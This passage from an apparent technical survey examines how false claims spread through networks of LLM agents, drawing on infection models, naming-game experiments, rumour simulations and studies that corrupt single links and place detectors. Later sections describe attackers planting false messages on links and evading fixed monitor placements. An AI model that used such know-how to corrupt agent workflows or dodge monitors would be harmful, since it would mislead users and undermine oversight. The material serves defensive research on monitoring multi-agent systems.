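The growth test gives no warning in a workflow without cycles. The longest chain in the medical example has four links, so A<sup>5</sup> = 0. If Au = ρu, then A<sup>5</sup>u = ρ<sup>5</sup>u, so ρ must be zero. The test becomes 0 > δ, which is false even if β = 1. At that value every agent copies everything, and an error by the planner is certain to reach the answer. The test concerns growth over many rounds, and the workflow ends too soon for that to matter. The ranking by v fails too, as eigenvector centrality did for this workflow in the last section.

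A finite sum works better. If each agent writes once, it has no earlier output to keep, so only transmission remains. An error at agent j contributes β<sup>k</sup> for every chain of k links from j to the output writer, and the total is the entry for that pair in

I + βA + β²A² + β³A³ + β⁴A⁴.

This is Katz's sum with α = β, restricted to chains that end at the output. The verifier scores β, the synthesiser β + β², each researcher β² + β³ and the planner 2β³ + 2β⁴. With β = 0.5, the synthesiser scores 0.75, the verifier 0.5, and the planner and each researcher 0.375. Outgoing Katz with α = 0.5 scored the planner far above the other agents because it also counted chains that end before the output.

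Above β ≈ 0.71, however, the planner wrongly scores higher than the synthesiser. Everything the planner contributes passes through the synthesiser, so an error that starts at the planner cannot be more likely to reach the answer. The sum is wrong because it counts overlapping chains separately. At β = 0.9, it gives 2.77 for the planner and 1.71 for the synthesiser, while the actual probabilities, if links transmit independently, are 0.95 and 0.98. The sum is a good approximation when β is small. At higher rates, this workflow is small enough to calculate the probabilities directly.

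### Fitting the infection model to agents

To test their model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials on each of four graphs, then searched for the β and δ that best reproduced the average share of agents with the codeword. The values of βρ(A) below follow from their fits.

| Graph | β | δ | βρ(A) | Final coverage | Mean squared error |
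|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% | 0.0008 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% | 0.0008 |
| Chain with a few random reverse links | 0.85 | 0.02 | depends on the links drawn | 82% | 0.0045 |
| Everyone writes to everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% | 0.0016 |

The chain confirms the problem with the growth test, because the codeword reached 92% of agents even though βρ(A) is below δ. In the star and the fully connected group, βρ(A) is so far above δ that the test's result is clear with almost no calculation.

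An error of 0.0008 means the fitted curve typically missed by about three percentage points. That is close, but each fit uses two free parameters to match only four points. The best β also ranges from 0.37 to 0.92, although the agents had the same codeword to copy. If β described the agents alone, it should be roughly constant. Perhaps each message counts for less when an agent reads four, as in the fully connected group, than when it reads one, as in the chain. Whatever the reason, an operator can't measure β on one graph and assume it holds on another.

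A more serious weakness for ranking agents is that the fits start every agent in the model at the same level, the average observed in the first round. This removes the position of the source, so a good fit is not evidence that the model can distinguish a dangerous source from a harmless one.

A separate experiment did vary the source, and its results only partly agree with the model. The researchers planted an outdated notice about a data source in systems with a central manager and three workers. In both frameworks tested, CrewAI and LangGraph, the infection rate was 100% when the notice started at the manager. When it started at a worker, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The eigenvector correctly ranks the manager first, but it puts the manager's long-run effect at only √3 (about 1.7) times a worker's, while the observed ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. With the values fitted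 to the star (β = 0.67, δ = 0), a claim that starts at a worker should also soon reach the hub and then everyone else. The gap may arise because managers trust workers less than workers trust managers. LangGraph's supervisor also chooses which worker acts next, so a worker with the outdated notice may seldom get a turn.

Fits to realistic attacks were rougher, with a mean squared error of 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 percentage points. CrewAI and LangGraph have the same star-shaped graph, but in one β was 0.22 and attacks succeeded 42% of the time, while in the other β was 0.47 and attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Wording mattered at least as much. In LangChain, whose graph is a one-way chain, false claims corrupted at most 3.3% of results when inserted bluntly and 85–97% when presented as company policy.

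### Whether more links mean more spread

A sender with more readers has a larger effect in the infection model, because each link carries the claim at full strength. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, examine this assumption with a model that separates receiving a claim from adopting it. An agent may reject the claim before repeating it, correct itself afterwards, and later forget the correction. If an agent that receives the claim adopts it with probability q, and τ is the total exposure one link carries before the sender corrects itself, an early error grows when

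qτρ(A) > 1.

If each sender instead divides a fixed total exposure b among its readers, the condition becomes qb > 1 for every graph in which all agents have readers, so extra links don't change the threshold. PageRank divides a sender's score in the same way. For language-model agents, the first version seems more accurate on the sending side, since a message doesn't get shorter when the software copies it to another reader.

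Links also help agents by letting them compare independent answers. Niu and colleagues calculate how many neighbours an agent needs for a majority vote to reach a target accuracy. With 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, a target of 90% requires 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12, a network can meet this target and keep errors from growing only if q is below about 0.52. The calculation assumes independent mistakes, which is optimistic for agents that run on the same model.

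In a finite group, cascades can occur below the threshold and fail to occur above it. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 outbreaks among 32 agents and counted an outbreak as a cascade when at least seven agents adopted the claim. With q = 1/3 and fixed exposure per link, the chance of a cascade was 4.6% when each agent had 16 neighbours, where the model predicts that errors die out, and 19.6% with 30 neighbours, where it predicts growth. When each sender's total exposure was fixed instead, the threshold condition was the same for every graph, but the chance of a cascade still ranged from 16% to 28% across graphs with q = 2/3.

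They also ran six agents on the model grok-4.3, with 36 invented tasks and a false claim planted at one agent. As the number of neighbours rose from two to four to five, the average number of neighbours that accepted the claim rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67, always a third of those exposed. This proportion resulted from the experiment's design, because the prompts stated how reliable each agent's own source and each incoming report were, and the agents followed these figures in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had a source less reliable than the incoming report, so only those two ever accepted the claim.

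The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how readily language models accept each other's claims, but it does show what limits spread. In the 12 tasks that the researchers ran to the end, the claim reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five. At 33%, every agent that could accept the claim had done so, so adding links could not spread it further.

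### Evidence from human networks

The case for k-shell decomposition rests on simulated infections in real human networks. Kitsak and colleagues started each infection from a single person and let each infected person pass it to each neighbour with a small probability. In a network of Swedish hospital patients, they compared two patients with 96 contacts each, one in shell 63 and the other in shell 26. Infections from the shell 63 patient spread widely, while those from the shell 26 patient mostly stayed nearby. Infections from a third patient, also in shell 63 but with only 65 contacts, spread about as widely as those from the first. Across the hospital network, picking the best spreaders by shell was usually about twice as accurate as picking them by degree, and picking them by betweenness was the least accurate.

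The advantage depends on the network having hubs at its edge. When the researchers rewired the links at random without changing anyone's number of contacts, all the hubs moved to the core and degree worked just as well. The advantage also depends on weak transmission. Kitsak and colleagues mostly used infection probabilities of 1–8% and note that, at high values, an infection covers almost the whole network wherever it starts. The rates that Xie and colleagues fitted to agents range from 22% to 98%. If those are typical, the position of the source may often matter little for final coverage in agent systems whose links run both ways, though it may still affect how soon the error arrives.

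When spreading starts from several sources at once, sources chosen by degree reach more people than sources chosen by k-shell. People in the innermost shell tend to be connected to each other, so they infect the same people. Choosing sources that are not directly linked largely removes the difference. Ghorbani and colleagues found a similar overlap when they simulated a rumour on ten real online networks and chose people to spread corrections. In 37 of 40 comparisons, the rumour spread less when the selection took into account whom the people already chosen could reach than when it used centrality alone. The best three agents to monitor may therefore not be the three with the highest centrality scores.

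In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds questioned how much well-placed sources matter. They simulated people who adopt an opinion once a large enough share of those they listen to hold it. Starting with an especially influential person usually made a large cascade only modestly more likely. It mattered more whether enough easily influenced people were connected to each other to carry the opinion on. Among the six grok-4.3 agents, the claim likewise stopped where the persuadable agents ran out, and no centrality measure computed from links alone can identify those agents.

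### Assumptions to test

The infection model, and the eigenvector and Katz scores that follow from it, depend on four assumptions that may fail for language models.

The model assumes that agents copy content unchanged. It records only whether an agent holds a claim, so it cannot represent a claim that becomes vaguer, stronger or partly correct as it spreads. The codeword experiment could not detect such changes either, because Xie and colleagues counted only exact copies as infections and excluded even those that differed only in capitalization.

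The model assumes the same transmission rate β for every link and the same recovery rate δ for every agent, whether the receiving agent is a sceptical reviewer or a formatter that copies whatever it receives. If transmission rates differ, the model can use a separate rate for each link, but the operator then needs measurements of those rates as well as the graph.

The derivation assumes that links stay fixed, since it multiplies by the same matrix in every round. This assumption may not hold in AutoGen, a framework for group chats between agents, where the system can choose the next speaker based on the conversation so far, so an error may change who acts next.

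The models treat each exposure to a false claim separately. In the linear model, two upstream agents with the same false claim have twice the effect of one, and in the full model each has an independent chance of passing it on. In both models, another copy of the claim can only help it spread, and a correct message does nothing to stop it. But a synthesiser that reads a wrong dose from one researcher and the right dose from the other may notice the conflict and check. If both researchers repeat the planner's mistake, the synthesiser may take their agreement as confirmation.

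## Well-connected agents in large populations of peers

In a large population of peers, well-connected agents have more influence than others, and most of their advantage seems to come from taking part in more conversations. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It placed agents that never change their answer at different points in networks of 10,000 agents. Overturning an established habit typically took about a sixth as many of these unchanging agents when they were placed at hubs as when they were placed at random.

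### The naming game

The agents in this experiment play a naming game, a standard model of how groups settle on conventions. In each interaction, two agents choose between two words, such as "he" and "she", without seeing each other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent remembers only its last five interactions, and its prompt does not mention a wider population that might come to agree.

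In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents and ten possible names, and the groups still converged on one name. They then added a committed minority of agents that always use a different name. The rest of the group switches to that name only if the minority exceeds a certain size, called the critical mass. The critical mass is about 25% in controlled experiments with people and 10–40% in theoretical models. Passaro and colleagues put the range for groups of language-model agents at 2–67%, depending on the model.

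In these earlier experiments, any agent could meet any other with equal probability, so no agent was better connected than the rest. Testing whether an agent's position matters requires a large network, where calling a language model for every interaction would be too expensive. Passaro and colleagues therefore reused response policies from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). With two words and five remembered interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 possible memories. Flint and colleagues prompted the model with each memory and recorded in a table the probability it assigned to each word. A simulated agent looks up its memory in the table and draws a word with those probabilities. Simulations with the tables closely matched runs that called the models directly. The tables cover eleven word pairs and four models,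 all now old: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. All agents in a population use the same model's table.

Passaro and colleagues compared four kinds of network, with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In the first, every agent can meet every other agent. In the second, every agent has exactly four links. The other two are random networks in which every agent has at least four links and some have many more, but one spreads its links much less evenly. With 10,000 agents, the less even network has an average of 8.6 links per agent and hubs with up to 100. The more even one has an average of 4.8, and 84% of its agents have four or five.

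### Overturning a convention from different positions

The placement test used the two random networks with 10,000 agents. Each run started with full consensus on one word, and every agent's memory contained only successful interactions with it. The researchers then committed a share of the agents to the other word, choosing those with the most links, those with the fewest, or a random set. The critical mass is the smallest committed share at which the population switched in at least half of 200 runs. Each median below covers 88 conditions, which combine four models, eleven word pairs and both directions of change.

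| Position of committed agents | Uneven network: share of agents | Uneven network: share of link ends | Nearly even network: share of agents | Nearly even network: share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most links (hubs) | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

Passaro and colleagues report the shares of agents. The shares of link ends follow from the degree distributions of their networks, and they help explain why hubs matter. Each interaction begins with a link drawn at random, and the agents at its two ends then play. An agent with k links therefore has an average of

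2k / ⟨k⟩

interactions per round, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and a round has as many interactions as there are agents. On the uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have 55 links on average and interact about 13 times per round. Agents with four or five links interact about once.

On the uneven network, 260 hubs take part in about as many interactions as 1,600 agents at random positions or 3,490 agents with few links. The critical mass therefore varies by a factor of 13 when counted in agents, but hardly varies when counted in link ends. This suggests that a population tips when its members meet committed agents often enough, and that a hub's position matters only because of how many links it has.

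The medians match, but individual word pairs can differ. QwQ populations that start with the less stable of "husband" and "wife" switch when 7.0% of agents are committed if those agents are hubs, 21.8% if they are chosen at random, and 39.0% if they have few links. These committed agents hold roughly 29%, 22% and 19% of all link ends. Attacking from hubs therefore still took the fewest agents, but hubs were less effective than their number of links would predict.

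A separate experiment on how consensus first forms also points to exposure. On the uneven network, hubs typically reached a given success rate in two-thirds as many rounds as agents with few links, but by then they had taken part in about eight times as many interactions. To test whether lasting neighbours contributed to this lead, the researchers reshuffled all links before every interaction while keeping each agent's number of links the same. The hubs' lead at a success rate of 80% was almost unchanged, so exposure alone accounts for it.

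Neighbours mattered at 60%, when the population is still divided. Reshuffling delayed agents with few links by 15% and hubs by 4%. An agent with four fixed neighbours can agree with them early, while a hub hears conflicting words from many neighbours. In six conditions, agents with few links reached 60% before the hubs did.

Much of the hubs' advantage comes from the rule for choosing who interacts. Drawing links at random makes an agent's activity proportional to its number of links. The researchers also tried drawing an agent at random and then one of its neighbours. Under that rule, an agent with 55 links would interact only about five times as often as one with four or five, compared with 13 times under the first rule. They compared how consensus forms under the two rules, but not how the effect of where committed agents are placed differs between them. An operator would need message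 logs as well as the declared graph to tell which rule is closer to a real system.

Passaro and colleagues ranked agents only by degree, not by PageRank, betweenness or k-shell decomposition. Their networks are also poorly suited to comparing these measures. All links run both ways, and without random jumps, PageRank on such a network is exactly proportional to degree. The links are also random apart from each agent's degree, and imposing this condition on Kitsak and colleagues' human networks removed k-shell's advantage over degree. Testing whether another measure adds anything to degree requires networks in which some hubs are on the periphery.

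### Exceptions by model and word pair

In every condition, the committed share needed stayed the same or rose from hubs to random positions, and from random positions to agents with few links. In some conditions, the differences were too small to matter.

Llama populations that start in agreement on "her" over "his", or on "short" over "tall", abandon that word even with no committed agents. For six of the other nine pairs, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 are enough to overturn agreement on the word that Llama favours less. The committed agents' position in the network hardly matters when almost any number of them is enough.

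At the opposite extreme, QwQ agents switch from one word to the other in three pairs ("straight" and "gay", "old" and "young", "husband" and "wife") only when nearly all of them are committed to the new word: 97.7% if the committed agents are at hubs, 99.2% if they are placed at random and 100% if they have few links. The reverse switch can require very few committed agents. For "straight" and "gay", 0.1% is enough if they are at hubs.

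The model and the word therefore matter more than where the committed agents are placed. When these agents are placed at random on the uneven network, the median critical mass ranges from 0.1% for Llama's less favoured words to 37% for QwQ's favoured ones. An operator who knew the network but not how the model responds could misjudge the risk by a factor of several hundred.

The shape of the network also affects different models differently. When committed agents are placed at random, the median share needed to overturn Phi-4's favoured words is 29% if everyone can meet everyone and 13% if each agent has four links. For Llama's favoured words, the share is 24% if everyone can meet everyone and 31% with four links. In GPT-4o populations of 10,000 with no committed agents, "she" always wins when everyone can meet everyone, but "he" wins 95% of the time when each agent has four links.

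The game is much simpler than most exchanges between agents. Neither word is right or wrong, so an agent has nothing to check, and its only reason to resist a word is the goal of matching its partner. A committed agent can only repeat its word, not argue for it. These results are better evidence about habits, such as a shared label or format, than about factual errors that a receiving agent could detect.

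### Rumours in free text

In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) put 100 GPT-4o-mini agents on a network with a few hubs and let them write freely. They introduced four rumours, including one about a living dinosaur in Yellowstone National Park. Over 500 steps, one agent at a time read the posts it could see, wrote a new one for its friends and updated its belief in each rumour.

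The researchers started rumours either at random agents or at those with the most friends, and chose the next agent to post either at random or with a preference for agents with many friends. All four rumours spread widely only when they started at the best-connected agents and those agents also posted more. When rumours started at random agents, the dinosaur rumour could still reach most agents, but the others did not catch on. With both choices random, no rumour spread far.

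As in the naming game, hubs mattered most when they were also more active. Content also mattered, since a rumour that the agents found plausible did not need to start at a hub to spread. The researchers measured the largest share of agents that believed each rumour. They selected agents by degree alone, so the experiment does not show whether any other feature of network position helps.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies belief cascades, the spread of a persuader's view from agent to agent. Its single-persuader setup uses five Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts and always puts the persuader at the most-followed account. This assumes that a hub is the best starting point without testing it.

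### When exposure is equal

A fairer test of network position would give a hub and a less connected agent the same number of chances to be heard. None of the placement experiments above does this. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) did hold exposure equal, but to test the related question of whether several sources persuade better than one.

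In each trial, twelve honest agents discussed a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content, over six rounds. In each of rounds two to six, every agent saw one adversarial post and four posts by honest agents. Either one account wrote all the adversarial posts or four accounts took turns, and in both cases the honest agents viewed adversarial posts a total of 60 times. The researchers measured how far the honest agents moved towards the adversary's side on a scale from −3 to 3.

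Across four smaller models, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than one, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.125. Across three larger models, they moved it 0.040 points less, with an interval from −0.113 to 0.035. Neither result is clearly different from zero. When a coordinated group has more influence than one account, greater reach may therefore be the reason. The researchers did not choose adversarial accounts by position, and every honest agent saw the same number of their posts, so the results do not show whether a central account is more persuasive than a peripheral one with the same reach.

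The number of messages also does not predict influence on its own, because timing matters. Nasim and Fay (2026) ran two opposing campaigns among 30 agents that wrote and revised opinions on a claim (*Competing Influence in LLM Populations*). Each campaign could deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds. The recipients were random, so this experiment did not test network position either.

They measured average opinion on the claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions, using a scale from −1 to 1, and compared it with runs that had no campaign. Opinion moved 0.15 points towards the claim when the supporting campaign delivered its messages early and the opposing one late, but only 0.03 when both were late. Each combination had only eight runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a similar pattern appeared on a second claim and a second kind of network.

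Nasim and Fay also found two ways an experiment can mismeasure influence. Opinions changed even without a campaign, and on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, this drift made up about two-fifths of the total change when both campaigns were active. The agent instructed to argue for that claim argued against it in 97% of its messages. Researchers who run a placement experiment without checking what the source agent writes could mistake its refusal to spread an error for a weak position in the network.

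### Spreading manipulators across communities

*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) compares centrality measures directly, using networks from Twitter and Reddit in which agents hold opinions between −1 and 1. At each step, one agent writes a post and the agents it can influence read it and revise their opinions. The researchers turned two, four or six agents into manipulators by pushing their opinions to the nearest extreme and making them post more often and resist change.

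The researchers chose manipulators at random, by number of outgoing links, by betweenness, or with a method that spreads them across communities. They measured polarisation as the variance of opinions. The community method consistently produced the most polarisation, and they describe random choice and the two centrality measures as less effective.

Considering agents' positions in the network, beyond their number of contacts, may therefore have helped here, but the community method also uses their opinions. It finds groups of agents with many links to one another and favours large groups with moderate opinions. It then alternates between groups that lean in opposite directions and, within each, picks well-connected agents that share the group's leaning. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of covering several groups from the benefit of knowing their opinions.

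The method also suits the outcome the researchers chose, which is polarisation measured by variance. Manipulators who all pull in one direction can reduce polarisation, because the variance would be zero if every agent moved to the same extreme. Putting manipulators on both sides avoids this. An operator worried about one false claim would care about how many agents adopt it, and the advantage might be smaller by that measure.

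Exposure mattered in this setting too. Raising the activity of all agents noticeably weakened the manipulators, because they then wrote a smaller share of the posts. Making manipulators immune to persuasion also had a large effect. When they could still be persuaded, they often drifted back, and polarisation came closer to its level without manipulation.

### How the number of contacts changes an agent's response

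An agent's number of contacts affects how it responds to others as well as how often others hear from it. Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Each agent's prompt gives the number of accounts it follows, k, and how many of them support the post, m. They measured the probability of sharing, f(m, k), by prompting a small model, mistral:7b, 200 times for each combination of m and k.

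An agent that saw support from 2 of 10 contacts shared the post at most 1% of the time, but one that saw support from 20 of 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction of supporters is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. A fixed number of supporters doesn't explain the results either. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share the post when about six contacts had shared it, while those with 152 contacts needed between 12 and 18. A well-connected agent therefore needs more supporters, but they can be a smaller fraction of its contacts.

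Each agent decides again whenever another contact shares the post. Its chance of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − Π<sub>m′=1…m</sub> (1 − f(m′, k)).

If the chance were 20% at each of three decisions, for example, the total would be 49%.

Baumann and Starnini fed these values into a mathematical model of cascades. The model closely predicted how far posts spread in full simulations with language models, including how many initial sharers a large cascade needed. They then replaced f with its average over all the numbers of contacts that occur, so the response depended only on the fraction of supporters. This changed the predicted cascade sizes on their most uneven network by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points. Agents with at least ten contacts made up 11% of that network but carried 94% of the weight in the average, so the average overstated how easily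 typical agents could be persuaded.

Passaro and colleagues' simulations leave out this effect. Their agents meet one partner at a time and use the same response table whether they have four links or a hundred. This design suits the naming game, but a deployed hub that reads many messages at once may respond differently from an agent that reads few.

How far a post spread on the same network also depended on its content. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent passed it on 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for each of the other three posts. On a sparse network, the gun post spread from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, while the reach of the others grew only gradually as the researchers added initial sharers.

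Baumann and Starnini always chose the initial sharers at random, so they did not test whether cascades spread further from hubs. Their model does give hubs' responses extra weight on uneven networks, because a post travelling along links is more likely to reach an agent with many links. They propose starting audits with those agents. The evidence comes from one language model and four posts, with a prompt that describes each agent as a user trying to maximise engagement. Agents had no memory of earlier decisions and saw only how many contacts supported a post, not any arguments that might have persuaded them.

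## Position and damage in small task workflows

Hubs in large populations have influence mainly because they take part in more conversations, but in a workflow each agent may write only once or twice. Li and colleagues used about 240,000 runs to test how position relates to harm in such workflows. They could predict fairly well which links do the most harm, but predictions based only on the graph were hardly better than chance.

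### Corrupting one link at a time

The researchers used eight communication graphs with five to seven agents each. Six are common designs: a chain, a ring, a hub surrounded by four agents, a hierarchy, a denser hybrid, and a mesh in which every agent writes to every other. The other two are random graphs.

The experiments also used three types of task. In customer service, the refund system described earlier decides 20 cases, with the records split among its agents. In software engineering, agents with five roles write short programs for 50 problems, and all of them see the full specification. In the debates, identical agents discuss 75 questions, mostly school mathematics, and all of them see each question. The results come from five open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, which are much weaker than today's best models.

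As in the refund example, Li and colleagues ran each task once untouched and once with a language model's false messages on a single link. They repeated this for every link and counted how often a correct result became wrong, which gave each link an attack success rate.

In customer service, the average success rate ranged from about 35% in the chain to 10% in the mesh, while in the debates it was no higher than 7%. An agent in a debate can reread the question, but a supervisor who receives a false purchase date can't look up the customer's record.

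### Predicting which links do the most harm

Li and colleagues wanted to rank links without using attack results. They considered eleven features and kept eight, six of which can be computed from the graph alone. A link's risk score rises if it has high betweenness, or if its two agents have no other route between them or only a long one. The score falls if either agent has many links.

The remaining two features come from clean runs, in which nobody attacks the system. Ablation removes a link, and masking keeps the link but replaces its messages with filler. In both cases, the feature is the resulting drop in accuracy:

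ablation(e) = acc(G) − acc(G without e)

masking(e) = acc(G) − acc(G with filler on e).

The ablation and masking measurements are both close to zero if a link's messages make no difference to the result. To calculate the final score, the researchers ranked the links on each of the eight features, reversed the ranks for features that lower the risk, and took the unweighted average. To keep the test fair, they measured ablation and masking on one set of tasks and counted successful attacks on another.

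The table shows what share of all successful attacks in customer service entered at the links each method selected.

| Method of choosing links | 10% of links | 20% of links |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph features alone | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| Graph features, ablation and masking | 33.9% | 42.9% |

With hindsight, choosing the 10% of links where attacks had succeeded most often would have covered 39.6%. Using the graph alone therefore closes about 6% of the gap between random choice and hindsight, and adding the clean runs closes 76%.

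The comparison covers the hub, chain, ring, hierarchy and hybrid graphs, which have only 4 to 14 links each. The number of links to check is rounded up, so "10% of links" nearly always means a single link, and random choice covers more than 10% of attacks.

The graph features do poorly partly because they often give different links the same score. In a one-way ring, every link has the same score on all six features. In a one-way chain of five agents, only betweenness varies, and it is the same for the two middle links. Ablation and masking then determine most of the ranking.

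Where the graph features do differ, they can be misleading. In the medical workflow from earlier sections, they give each researcher's link to the synthesiser a score of 0.64, the planner's links 0.62, and the links into and out of the verifier 0.58. The link from the synthesiser to the output writer scores lowest, at 0.22, because a detour runs through the verifier and because the link's endpoints have several links. But the verifier sends only comments, so masking the direct link would leave the output writer with comments and no draft. Even if ablation and masking both ranked this link first, it would come last overall, because those two measures make up only a quarter of the score.

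This suggests that equal weights are not ideal, but fitting the weights to attack results didn't help. Li and colleagues measured the area under the coverage curve as the share of checked links rises from none to all. A random order gives about 0.5. The equal-weight score reached 0.650, while fitted weights reached 0.630 on graphs left out of the fitting. Fitted weights reached 0.641 with ablation and masking alone, and 0.473 with the graph features alone. The graph features therefore seem to add little once the clean runs are available.

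Masking alone may be enough. Adding it to the graph features raised coverage at the 20% level by 19.4 percentage points, compared with 14.3 for ablation and 18.0 for both together. Using both takes one ordinary run and two altered runs per link, or 21 runs per task for the ten links of the hierarchy.

Two of the discarded features sound just as sensible. Measuring how much the receiving agent's reply changes when the message it receives is masked added only 0.3 points to coverage, and measuring how close the receiver is to the final decision reduced coverage by 4.4 points. A message can change the next agent's wording a lot without changing the result, and a link near the end of a workflow isn't necessarily dangerous.

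The ranking also works much less well when agents share information. In software engineering, it covered only 1.2 points more than random choice, at both 10% and 20% of links. On the random graphs, where customer-service agents had many alternative routes, its average rank correlation with measured harm was 0.19, and the correlation was clearly above zero for only one of the five models. The number of tasks is also small. The 20 customer-service cases were split into two sets, so each ablation or masking score rests on roughly ten cases. Without an attack, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 40% of the cases in the hierarchy, which leaves eight that an attack could spoil.

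However, the ranking carried over when Li and colleagues rebuilt the customer-service system in LangGraph. Their original scores had rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.86 with the harm they measured in the rebuilt system with two models.

### Using the ranking to place a detector

Covering an attack may not stop it, because a detector can miss the false message. Li and colleagues therefore placed a detector on the chosen links. It compares a message's claims with the receiver's evidence from other sources. If the detector flags the message, the system replaces it with a neutral placeholder and reruns the rest of the workflow.

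As mentioned earlier, 32.2% of attacks were prevented on the highest-ranked fifth of links. The figure for a random fifth was 14.0%. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap (21–44% and 0–29%) because they come from only ten combinations of model and graph.

However, accuracy on ordinary tasks was lower with the better placement (93.3%) than with random placement (97.4%), even though the detector wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages in both cases. A false alarm probably does more damage on a link that the system relies on, and those are also the links where a monitor can prevent the most harm.

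Doubling the share of monitored links to 40% raised the prevention rate only from 32.2% to 33.1%. Even with a detector on every link, about two-thirds of attacks got through, so a better detector would have helped more than adding monitors. The detector depends on the receiver having other evidence, but the most harmful links may be those that carry information the receiver can't get elsewhere.

An attacker can exploit a fixed ranking. In three sparse graphs, the researchers protected the two highest-ranked links and let an attacker corrupt three. An attacker who targeted the three highest-ranked links succeeded 9.2% of the time. An attacker who knew which links were protected and targeted the next three succeeded 58.3% of the time. Picking the two protected links at random from the top four before each run reduced the informed attacker's success rate to 47.8% but raised the simpler attacker's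 to 12.8%.

The ranking is less useful if attackers can use only the links that outsiders can realistically reach. Protecting the highest-ranked of these links reduced the attack success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub graph, but made no difference in the ring, hybrid and mesh graphs.

### Why well-connected endpoints lower a link's score

In this ranking, a link is safer when the agents at either end have many links, whereas in a large population, a convention is easiest to overturn from the hubs. The results differ because agents in the naming game have nothing to check a word against, while a supervisor that reads four reports about a refund can notice when one contradicts the others, so extra incoming links give it extra evidence.

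The experiments also differ in what they corrupt. Li and colleagues falsify a single link, so if a hub writes to four agents, three of them still receive the true message and may pass it on. If the hub itself is wrong, all four receive a false message. A hub can therefore be unsafe even if every link leaving it has a low score.

The evidence that well-connected endpoints protect against attacks is also indirect. Li and colleagues decided in advance that such endpoints should lower the score, and the graph-only ranking that includes them barely beat random choice. The best support comes from comparing whole graphs, where attacks on single links succeeded less often in the mesh than in the chain.

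When the attacker is an agent, hubs are dangerous in small systems too. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) placed one attacker among six agents and measured how often it had succeeded by round ten. Averaged over six model families, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time at the hub of a star, 24% at an outer position, and 33% when all six agents wrote to each other.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, tested almost the reverse situation, with one good agent among seven. The good agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, while the "malicious" ones ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, 94% of the agents' final answers were right when the good agent was at the hub of a star, compared with 34% when it was at an outer position. On mathematics problems the difference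 was smaller, at 87% and 74%. Each type had only ten questions, but the results suggest that the hub matters less when agents can work out the answer themselves.

Li and colleagues rank links, not agents, and there is no simple way to convert one ranking into the other. Adding up the scores of an agent's outgoing links would assume that the harm adds up too, but it did not when they corrupted several links together. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time with the two highest-ranked links corrupted, 46% with three and 47% with five. An operator who needs a ranking of agents has to test whole agents, as *IF-MAP* (2026) does by altering one agent's prompt at a time.

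### Whether denser graphs are safer

The result that attacks succeed less often in dense graphs appears to contradict Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They took 500 multiple-choice questions that six GPT-3.5 agents had answered correctly as a group, and instructed one agent to give a wrong answer. Their score for a graph is

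(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> / √d<sub>i</sub>,

where f<sub>i</sub> is 1 if agent i's wrong answer makes the group's answer wrong and 0 otherwise, d<sub>i</sub> is the agent's number of links, and N is the number of agents. The score was highest in the fully connected graph and up to 19% lower in the chain. The division by √d<sub>i</sub> also favours dense graphs. With six fully connected agents, each harmful error counts as only 0.45, compared with 0.71 or 1 in a chain, so the difference in actual errors is probably larger than the scores suggest.

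Dense graphs also spread correct answers better. The researchers gave one agent the right answer to each of 500 questions that the group had got wrong. The score rose by 10.5% as they added links until the chain became a fully connected graph. Accuracy on ordinary questions was highest at a moderate density.

Much of the conflict between findings arises because some teams corrupt an agent and others corrupt a single link. Corrupting an agent does more in a dense graph because its wrong answer reaches more readers, while corrupting one link affects a smaller part of what the receiver reads. In a mesh of five agents, a false message arrives with three others, but in a one-way chain it may be all the receiver gets from the rest of the system.

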